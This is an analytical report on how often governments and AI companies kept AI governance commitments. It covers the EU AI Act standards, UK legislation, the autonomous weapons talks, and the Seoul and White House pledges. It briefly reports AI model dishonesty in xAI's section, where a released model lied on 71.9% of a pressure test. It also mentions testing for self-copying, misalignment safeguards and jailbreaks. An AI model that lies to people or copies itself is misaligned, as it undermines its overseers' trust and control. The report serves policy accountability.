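| Bletchley summit: follow-up in France | Nov 2024 | Held in Feb 2025 | Delay |
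| Seoul summit: proposals for shared risk thresholds | Feb 2025 | No shared thresholds | Non-performance |
| Expert group on autonomous weapons finishes its work | End of 2025 | Weakened text in Sept 2026 | Delay, dilution |
| UN: first Global Dialogue on AI Governance | July 2026 | Held on 6–7 July 2026 | None |

Other countries and international bodies met four of the eleven commitments on time (36%). Three of the seven they missed had soft wording, such as a "preferred" date or an "ambition". Without those three, they met four of eight. These are prominent cases rather than a random sample, so neither figure is precise.

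### The UK's frontier AI bill

The Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto. After winning, Labour repeated the promise in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's plans for Parliament, but in vaguer terms and without a date. That November, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the government would legislate within the next year.

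The UK did not keep its timetable for AI legislation. In October 2026 ministers were still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). The following month, the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The report lists ten gaps. For example, no law gives the government access to new models before release, makes developers report serious incidents, or lets anyone halt a dangerous deployment. The UK's AI Security Institute tests many frontier models, but it depends on the companies' cooperation.

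On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the UK business secretary, rejected calls for a law to regulate frontier AI and said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He argued that no country could pass such a law alone, and that the UK might lose access to the best models if it tried. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP and committee chair, replied that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. The EU has imposed duties on the same developers since August 2025, so one jurisdiction can evidently pass such a law, but developers would give up a much larger market by leaving the EU than by leaving the UK.

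An interview doesn't formally cancel a promise. Still, a planner should treat this one as withdrawn unless the government reverses itself.

Part of it may still become law through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in mid-October the government added a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Ministers could choose when to use that power, so it is much weaker than requiring every developer to have its models tested.

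### Rules that started on time in China and South Korea

Chinese regulators issued their labelling rules in March 2025, to take effect on 1 September. Companies that generate text, images, audio or video with AI must label it visibly and also embed a hidden label in the file, and online platforms must check for those labels. A mandatory technical standard for the labels also took effect on 1 September. The EU's similar marking duty started eleven months later.

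China's regulators had an easier task than the EU's. They wrote the rules themselves, set a date only six months ahead, and had the standard ready before they announced it.

China has been less punctual with a general AI law. In 2023 and 2024, the State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft in its list of bills to prepare for the legislature. In 2025 it dropped the draft from the list and mentioned only general work on AI legislation. These annual plans are statements of intent, and Chinese bills often stay on them for years, so this is weaker evidence of slippage than a missed legal deadline.

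South Korea's legislature passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024. The act covers "high-impact" AI, a category close to the EU's high-risk systems, and requires companies to tell people when they are using generative AI. It also sets safety duties for the largest models. These requirements all took effect on 22 January 2026, as planned, so South Korea applied a broad set of duties to sensitive uses of AI before the EU did.

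The science ministry, however, decided not to impose fines for at least the first year. This grace period was not in the law, unlike the EU's planned one-year lag before fines on general-purpose models, and the ministry announced it only after the act had passed. It therefore counts as a delay, even though the act still applied from the planned date. The delay may not change companies' behaviour much, because the maximum fine is only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

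### Bills in Canada and Brazil

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill on privacy. It would have regulated "high-impact" systems, and officials expected it to take effect no earlier than 2025. The bill was still in committee when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament in January 2025, which ended the bill. After the election that April, the new AI minister said he would not bring the act back in full.

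In December 2024, Brazil's Senate passed a general AI bill with risk categories similar to the EU's. The Chamber of Deputies had not voted on it a year later.

The Canadian and Brazilian bills are not in the table because neither country's legislature had finished adopting them. The table includes Kyle's promise because a government with a large majority can introduce a bill whenever it likes. China, South Korea and the UK made five dated promises and kept two, or 40%. Counting the Canadian and Brazilian bills as failures would lower that to two of seven, or 29%.

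A planner still has to allow for bills that fail, but separately from the risk of delay. Someone in 2023 who expected Canadian rules in 2025 needed to estimate both the chance that Parliament would pass the bill and the chance that the rules would then start on time.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. The treaty requires its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024.

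Signing a treaty mostly signals that a country intends to join. The treaty binds a country only after that country and enough others have ratified it. Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* explains that the Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from the Council's member states.

The EU was the first to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention, on 15 May 2026, 20 months after signing it (Council of Europe, 2026). In late October 2026 it was still the only one of the 21 signatories to have ratified, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Its ratification doesn't count towards the three required from Council of Europe member states, because the EU isn't a member state. Fifteen of the other signatories are, including the UK, Norway, Switzerland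 and Ukraine. The US signed on the first day, under President Biden, and has not ratified.

Eunews reports that three months must pass after the fifth ratification, and the treaty then takes effect on the first day of the following month. If four more countries ratified it in January 2027, it would take effect on 1 May.

But nobody set a date for the convention to take effect, so it isn't late. At the signing, the organisation's secretary general hoped only for quick ratifications, so that the treaty could take effect "as soon as possible".

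The convention's effect on companies will also vary, since each party chooses how to cover the private sector. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies directly. The EU declared that it would apply them through its AI Act, so the postponement of the Act's high-risk duties also delays much of the convention's effect on companies there.

### The 2026 target for a treaty on autonomous weapons

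Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person making the decision. In July 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged governments to "conclude, by 2026, a legally binding instrument" banning those that work without human control (quoted by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups). He repeated the date that October in a joint appeal with the head of the Red Cross, according to Human Rights Watch (2023), and again in 2025 in a UN message titled *Lethal Autonomous Weapon System ‘Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant and Should Be Banned’*.

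Governments will miss that target. It isn't in the table because it came from a secretary-general, and the states that would have to conclude the treaty had never agreed to the date.

Those states did set themselves a softer deadline. They discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023 they told an expert group to finish its work on a possible instrument "preferably before the end of 2025" (Stop Killer Robots). The group agreed on a text in early September 2026 (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026), eight months late but in time for the November conference that was to decide what came next. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the text as heavily watered down.

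The November conference went the same way. The parties decide by consensus, which in practice gives each of them a veto. Løvold traces how the proposal changed over five days:

- Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. A dozen states wanted it within a year.
- By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
- On Friday afternoon, the proposal was for a "framework protocol" that would mainly spell out existing law.
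- At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, it called for negotiating an "instrument" with prohibitions and restrictions, and left open whether it would be binding.
- By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The UN expert group on autonomous weapons now has 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss chair called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. But by Stop Killer Robots' count, 98 states supported or were open to negotiating a binding treaty, and a few others blocked the negotiations.

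A binding rule is therefore years away even if the new schedule holds. The most recent protocol to the same convention, on unexploded munitions, was adopted in 2003 and took effect three years later. At that pace, a protocol adopted at the end of 2028 would take effect in late 2031, and only for countries that had ratified it. The majority could move faster by negotiating elsewhere without Russia and the US, but the treaty would not bind those two countries, which are among the main military powers.

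### Follow-up to the AI summits

The UK held the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries there agreed to meet again and commissioned a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. The Seoul summit took place 19 days late and the Paris summit three months late. The report came out on schedule, with an interim version in May 2024 and the full version in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit.

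Governments did less well when a promise required them to agree on limits. In Seoul, 27 countries and the EU said they aimed to develop proposals for thresholds at which a model's abilities would pose severe risks, for discussion before the Paris summit. The joint statement from Paris in February 2025 contained no such thresholds, and the US and the UK declined to sign it. UN India (2026) reports that Guterres called for cooperation through the UN at the next summit, held in New Delhi in 2026.

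The Seoul summit also produced a plan, with no deadline, for a network of government AI safety institutes. The network first met that November and still exists under a new name. A count that excludes undated promises therefore misses some successes too.

The UN has kept to its timetable for discussing AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which has the power to regulate. The Dialogue was due to hold its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026. According to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026), the panel issued a warning about catastrophic harm in June 2026, and the Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July.

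### New promises to watch

On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). As with his weapons target, he has no power to deliver it. His term is close to its end, as Dominican Republic Post's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026) notes, and he will leave office before the deadline, so a successor will have to take up the idea.

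A year would be fast by UN standards. World leaders agreed in September 2024 to create the scientific panel and the Dialogue, and the General Assembly took eleven months to settle how they would work. The Dialogue first met ten months later. A framework with real oversight would be much more contentious than two advisory bodies.

Other efforts have no deadline. Uuk reports that the EU is pursuing a global AI pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and its leaders hope the Democrats' victory in the US midterms will help. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said only that the pact would take time. In the UK, Byrne's committee is taking evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which it wants the government to pursue when the country chairs the G20 in 2027.

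The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, agreed on 9 November 2026, has the most specific promises. President Emmanuel Macron's office published the text as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories made three main commitments:

- They will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and create a public repository for them.
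- They accept responsibility according to their role. Developers, for instance, will build ways to shut down their models, including during training.
- They will share information about serious incidents, and governments will give whistleblowers secure channels for raising concerns.

Sources differ on who signed the Paris declaration. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine of each. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, and omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The US, China, Google and Meta are on neither list.

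The text calls for "tangible and immediate results" but sets no dates. Some of its promises are also heavily qualified. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and part of the signatories' commitment on incidents is only to explore whether a new way of cooperating would help. Stanciuc notes that governments still have no shared risk limits, two and a half years after they said in Seoul that they would work on them. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call is too weak.

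### Why an undated promise can't be late

Seven of the 11 dated promises in the table slipped, or 64%. A promise without a date can't miss a deadline, so counting undated promises as "not late" would lower that rate. Adding the Paris Call's three undated commitments in this way would reduce it to seven of 14, or 50%, even though nobody had delivered anything more.

A government or official can also make a record look better by dropping a date, because it is hard to tell when an undated commitment has been missed. Three days after the weapons conference ended, Guterres told the Security Council that states should "urgently" launch negotiations on a binding treaty. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) mentions no new target year to replace 2026.

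It is fairest to leave undated promises out of the slippage rate and report their age instead. The UK's promise in the King's Speech was almost 29 months old when Reynolds rejected the idea. In late October 2026, the Council of Europe's convention had been open for signature for more than 25 months and was four ratifications short of entering into force.

Outsiders can also set a date, such as 9 November 2027, a year after the Paris Call, to check whether the public repository exists, whether evaluation results appear in a standard format, and whether each government that signed has opened a channel for whistleblowers. The UK will be a useful test if the Dutch list is right, because the MPs' committee named weak whistleblower protection as one of its ten gaps nine days after the Call.

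## Have AI companies kept their voluntary commitments?

AI companies have kept a little over half of the voluntary commitments that researchers have counted, and fewer if a commitment counts as kept only when the company delivered everything it promised. On average, public evidence confirmed that companies had kept 53% of their 2023 commitments to the White House. Of the 16 companies that promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish a safety framework, ten did so, but only about six of those frameworks covered everything promised.

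### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models before release, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The companies agreed to start immediately, with no later deadline.

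*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight commitments, using evidence from what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%). The whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

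The average company met 53.3% of the indicators, or 16 of the 30, though the paper's abstract gives 54% and the journal's web page 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, but Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The results for individual indicators varied even more:

| Indicator | Companies with public evidence, of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports what its model can do | 16 |
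| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Reports what its model should not be used for | 15 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Tests its model for every type of risk listed | 2 |
| Gives its trust and safety team real power or resources | 2 |
| Has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Helps citizens understand AI | 0 |

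Companies did best on commitments they had commercial reasons to keep anyway, such as describing what a new model can do. They did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. One passage in the paper gives this average as 22.9%, but the paper's company scores average 17%.

### Why silence counts as failure

A company scored zero on an indicator if the researchers found no public document showing that it had done the work, even if it had done the work without publishing anything about it. The companies had promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments, so not reporting on the other seven doesn't break a promise.

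This matters most for model weights, because describing a company's defences in detail could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this risk but note that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably disclose more. That is a good argument for more disclosure, but it doesn't show that the 11 companies that scored zero leave their models unprotected.

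Other scoring choices raised the companies' scores. Eight companies that did not make models that generate audio or images received full marks for labelling such content. Without those 32 points, the average falls to about 50%. Companies also got credit for modest steps. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

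The 53% is therefore the share of commitments that outsiders could confirm, much like Stanford's count for Biden's executive order. The share that companies kept could be higher or lower.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Some of the ten mostly don't develop their own models, so a promise to guard model weights hardly applied to them. For someone worried about the most capable models, the 74% is more relevant. But it doesn't show that the pledge changed anything, because the study doesn't measure what the companies would have done without the pledge.

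A company can also keep a vague promise without achieving much. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that most of them were technically meeting most of the commitments. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders who found flaws, but their programmes excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk named in the commitments. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

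### The safety frameworks promised in Seoul

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, each would publish a framework explaining how it measures severe risks, the threshold at which it would consider them intolerable, and how it would keep them below that threshold. A company that could not keep them below it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The frameworks were due by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025.

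Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined three days before the deadline, as MLex (2025) reported, which brought the total to 20.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, keeps a list of the frameworks. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025) counted 12, ten from the original 16 companies and two from the late joiners Magic and Nvidia. One of the ten, xAI's, was only a draft, so at most nine of the original 16 had a finished framework by the summit.

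The promise probably had some effect. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks when they signed, and seven other companies, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, published their first frameworks afterwards.

METR still listed 12 frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Six of the original companies had not published one: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. MiniMax and 01.AI had not published one either.

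Few EU governments were on time with the NIS2 cybersecurity directive, but most caught up within a year and a half. The AI companies, by contrast, started at 63% and stayed there. A late government risks a fine, whereas Mistral's promise in Seoul to publish a framework was unenforceable.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, records that two of the missing companies, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), still had no published framework. Z.ai largely defers to Chinese regulation, according to the institute. Mistral has objected to the index as a whole, telling Axios that the approach penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. That may be a reason to write a different kind of framework, but Mistral had promised to publish one.

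### Counting documents or grading them

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the companies' frameworks nine days after the deadline, and its results were harsher than METR's list suggests. It found that ten of the 16 companies had failed to fulfil every part of the promise. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

METR's list shows whether a document exists, and METR says that including a framework does not endorse its content. The Midas Project judged whether each document did what the company had promised. xAI's draft and Meta's framework are both on METR's list, but The Midas Project found that neither met this stricter test. Meta's framework promised security against theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which lets Meta decide how much protection is worth paying for.

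METR's own analysis gives a similar result. As of December 2025, nine of the 12 frameworks had thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. The Seoul promise covered all of these, but only six companies' frameworks included all three: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The table applies five tests to the original 16 companies.

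| Test | Companies that pass | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published anything relevant, including IBM's summary of its AI governance and Samsung's framework for AI on devices | 12 | 75% |
| Published a frontier safety framework, including xAI's draft | 10 | 63% |
| Published a finished framework by the summit | 9 at most | 56% |
| Framework has thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment (December 2025) | 6 | 38% |
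| Fulfilled every part of the promise, according to The Midas Project (February 2025) | 6 | 38% |

The last two rows don't contain the same six companies, because The Midas Project gave Meta a failing grade. Grading takes judgment, and another grader might pass four companies or eight. Counting documents is more reliable but less informative about safety.

Publishing a framework is also easier than following it. Seven of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index had signed the Seoul commitments. Two years after they signed, the institute lists Anthropic and Meta as having put most of their frameworks into practice, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still doing so.

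The index also grades companies on the quality of their safety work, not on whether they kept their word. Z.ai and Alibaba both got a D- for their frameworks, although only Z.ai had promised to publish one. Overall, Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Axios notes that several of the seven graders share the institute's concerns about catastrophic AI risk. A panel more sceptical of those concerns might have given higher grades, but that would not change which companies have published a framework.

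### Promises by individual companies

Some companies have made dated or measurable promises of their own. No complete list of these exists, and the best-known cases come mostly from watchdogs that look for failures, so the table can't show how often such promises slip.

| Promise | Due | What happened | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 20% of its 2023 computing power for work on controlling superintelligence | July 2027 | Main team reportedly got 1–2% and closed in May 2024 | Not due, disputed |
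| xAI: final safety framework | 10 May 2025 | Published 20 August 2025 | Delay |
| xAI: no release of a model that lies half the time or more on a set test | From 20 August 2025 | Released a model that scored 71.9% a week later | Non-performance, disputed |
| Google: new safety tests after a big jump in performance | February 2026 | New model card a week after release | Delay, disputed |
| OpenAI: extra safeguards for models with "High" hacking ability | February 2026 | Released a model without all of them | Non-performance, disputed |
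| Anthropic: publish the standing instructions for its chatbot | From August 2024 | Still doing so in 2026 | None |

**OpenAI's computing power.** In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on the problem over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received close to 20%. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. Tech Brew's summary of a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation puts the team's share at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

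OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. It later told US senators that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company and that OpenAI was still honouring it. The original announcement gives this some support, since OpenAI said there that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI also introduced the new team as its main research bet on the problem, and the team's leader said the team had struggled to get computing power.

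Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it is keeping the pledge, because the company never explained how it would calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said the team itself didn't know whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. The four years end in July 2027, so technically OpenAI hasn't missed the deadline yet. The pledge has also become much easier to keep, because it covers only the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, a small part of what the company has now.

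**xAI's framework.** xAI published an eight-page draft in February 2025, in time for the Paris summit, and said it would finish the framework by 10 May. It missed that date (Çelebi, 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*). The full version is dated 20 August, more than three months after xAI's own deadline and six months after the one set in Seoul.

The new version set a numerical limit for releasing a model, which most companies avoid doing. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) committed the company to keeping its models' dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. Although that limit is very lenient, xAI released a coding model with a rate of 71.9% a week later, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was meant for coding.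 The framework's release criterion makes no such exception, and Gallagher, who writes for The Midas Project, argues that a dishonest model is more dangerous when it can act on its own, as coding models often do.

A later xAI model scored 49%, just inside the limit. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, the sections on loss of control and on accepting risks no longer give a figure. The decision on whether to accept risks instead reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". Outsiders can't check that judgment as they could check a published score against the old limit.

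Developers usually publish a model card with each major release, describing the model and its safety test results. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without any safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). In the framework it published the next month, xAI says only that it "may publish" test results, so a missing report would not clearly violate the framework.

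Google's framework is firmer and requires new risk tests when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told The Midas Project that the existing tests applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. It later added that further tests had shown the update was safe enough to release.

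Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update and published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update, which would make the card seven days late. If so, the delay was short, but the public had access to the model throughout.

Companies have also kept some promises, though these get less attention. Anthropic has published the standing instructions for its Claude chatbot since August 2024 and logged changes to them, according to the Future of Life Institute, although it leaves out the descriptions of the model's tools. xAI made a similar promise in 2025, after two unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions, but by June 2026 it had not updated its public copy since December 2025.

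Anthropic also kept a promise even though it lost a Pentagon contract as a result. It refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. But the institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

### Promises that depend on rivals

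Google DeepMind and OpenAI have made parts of their frameworks conditional on what other companies do. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind describes some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that it may not adopt them unless others do. It explains that some safeguards benefit society much less unless every company with similarly capable models uses them.

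In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Both clauses weaken the Seoul promise, which had no exception for rivals' conduct. The companies' reasoning has some merit, since one company's restraint may do little to protect anyone if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model. But a company is most tempted to drop a safeguard when a competitor is ahead, so the exception applies when the promise is most needed. Two companies could also each cite the other's weaker safeguards to justify weakening their own.

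In February 2026, Anthropic made a similar argument when it dropped its commitment to pause development. The Future of Life Institute counts four companies that have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. All four are among the six companies whose frameworks had every element in METR's analysis. The institute's index does not cover the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

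Newer promises also depend on other developers acting. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the institute, each would act only if the other leading developers, including those in China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. None of them defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide.

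### Pledges that have become law

California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish a framework, the central promise made at Seoul, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027. The EU's code of practice also asks its signatories for one. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

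In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "High" for hacking ability. OpenAI's framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend, for any model with that rating. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not seem to meet this requirement.

OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous and the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It said this model had not shown that ability, though the company had no robust way to test for it. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped rankings for working autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release.

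In 2026, unlike in earlier years, the Midas Project could allege that OpenAI had broken SB 53, a California law that carries fines. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can adopt any safety plan it likes and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

That freedom gives companies a reason to promise less. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with it, according to Gallagher. It defines levels of risk but doesn't commit Anthropic to particular safeguards at each level. Anthropic's more detailed policy remained voluntary, so the company could weaken it without affecting its legal duties.

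xAI did not keep two documents. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated two days before SB 53 took effect, states that it complies with the California law. The version of June 2026 follows the EU code's list of risks, and took effect about a month before the Commission could start fining developers. It covers more than the August 2025 framework did. For example, it adds the risk that people could use a model for large-scale manipulation, and promises a full risk assessment at least once a year. But it is also the version whose key sections no longer contain the honesty limit.

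Gallagher concludes that someone other than the companies should write minimum standards, just as firms don't write their own accounting rules. She also cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who considers SB 53's flexibility a strength because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to know the best standards. The two views are compatible if an expert body writes the standards and updates them often, but none exists yet for frontier AI.

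SB 53's specific duties can go further than the companies' own policies. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of serious incidents. SB 53 now requires OpenAI to report critical incidents to the state.

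## Why do some commitments slip and others hold?

AI commitments slip most often when they depend on a document or institution that isn't ready and nobody can force the people responsible to finish it. Lobbying, lawsuits and changes of government also move dates, but each was present in some cases where the date held.

The technical standards for the EU's AI Act were late for several of these reasons, and the delay led the EU to postpone the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems.

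### The European AI standards committee

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. *Making digital regulation work* (2025) explains that legislators deliberately kept the Act's requirements for high-risk systems abstract and left the details to technical standards. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the committee has to work out how a firm would measure and document that.

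Adam Leon Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, describes the committee as the biggest and most inclusive that anyone in the field has seen, with hundreds of experts from 35 countries. Many of them had never drafted a standard before, according to the committee's own presentation to the Council of the EU. In March 2025 the committee issued advice on running meetings with many experts and a paper on managing the stress of heavy workloads, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which takes part in the committee.

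The subject is also new. The committee couldn't simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, because the European Commission judged that its concept of "risk" and its aims differed from the Act's. Smith points out that the Commission also wanted standards in some other areas where no established practice existed.

A draft normally goes through these steps:

1. A working group writes it and deals with members' objections.
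2. National standards bodies put it out for public comment and vote on it, a stage called the Enquiry.
3. The working group deals with the comments.
4. The national bodies hold a Formal Vote on the final text.
5. The Commission checks the standard against the law and cites it in the Official Journal.

The first step alone can take many months. In late 2025, the working group on risk management was reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider points in a single draft, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). At 15 minutes each, the requests would take more than 100 hours of meetings.

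Commission officials attend as observers, but they don't draft or vote. In February 2025, two months before the original deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. Later that year the Commission decided that the cybersecurity draft also fell short, and the drafters began a comprehensive rewrite. These reviews added work, but without them the Commission might have had to reject finished standards.

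People close to the process disagree about the main cause of the delay. Commission officials blamed a shortage of technical expertise when they spoke to the committee in November 2025. In its presentation, the committee stressed the complexity of the subject, the time needed to reach consensus and the number of newcomers. Both accounts could be true, because a committee with hundreds of members can still have too few who can write a standard on testing for bias. In December 2025, ETUC reported that the standard on datasets still needed more contributors.

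The deadlines were also unrealistic. The Commission set the first one more than a year before legislators finished the Act. The second was August 2025, but Euronews reported that the standards bodies had announced that April that the work would run into 2026.

European standards are often late in other fields too. Smith cites delays to standards for medical devices, radio equipment and machinery, and a revision of the cement standard that has been under way for over a decade. He suggests that AI may be a little harder to standardise than cement.

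### The shortcut of October 2025

On 30 September 2025, the technical board that oversees CEN and CENELEC's work froze new AI projects that weren't part of the Commission's request. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two more unusual measures the board adopted two weeks later. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would see them only for final comments. CEN and CENELEC could also publish a standard straight after a positive vote at the Enquiry, without a Formal Vote.

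Skipping the Formal Vote means the committee deals with the Enquiry comments in the next version of the standard. A mistake spotted during the Enquiry might therefore be published anyway and corrected later.

Many of the experts objected strongly (Bertuzzi, *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts*, 2025). The leaders of several projects wrote to CEN and CENELEC asking them to restore the normal process (MLex, *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process*, 2025). They argued that giving the work to handpicked experts broke the organisations' own rules and the basic principles of standardisation. Supporters replied that the Enquiry would stay open to everyone and that the measures were temporary. According to ETUC, the committee's chair then drew up a plan to carry out the decisions while taking the experts' concerns into account.

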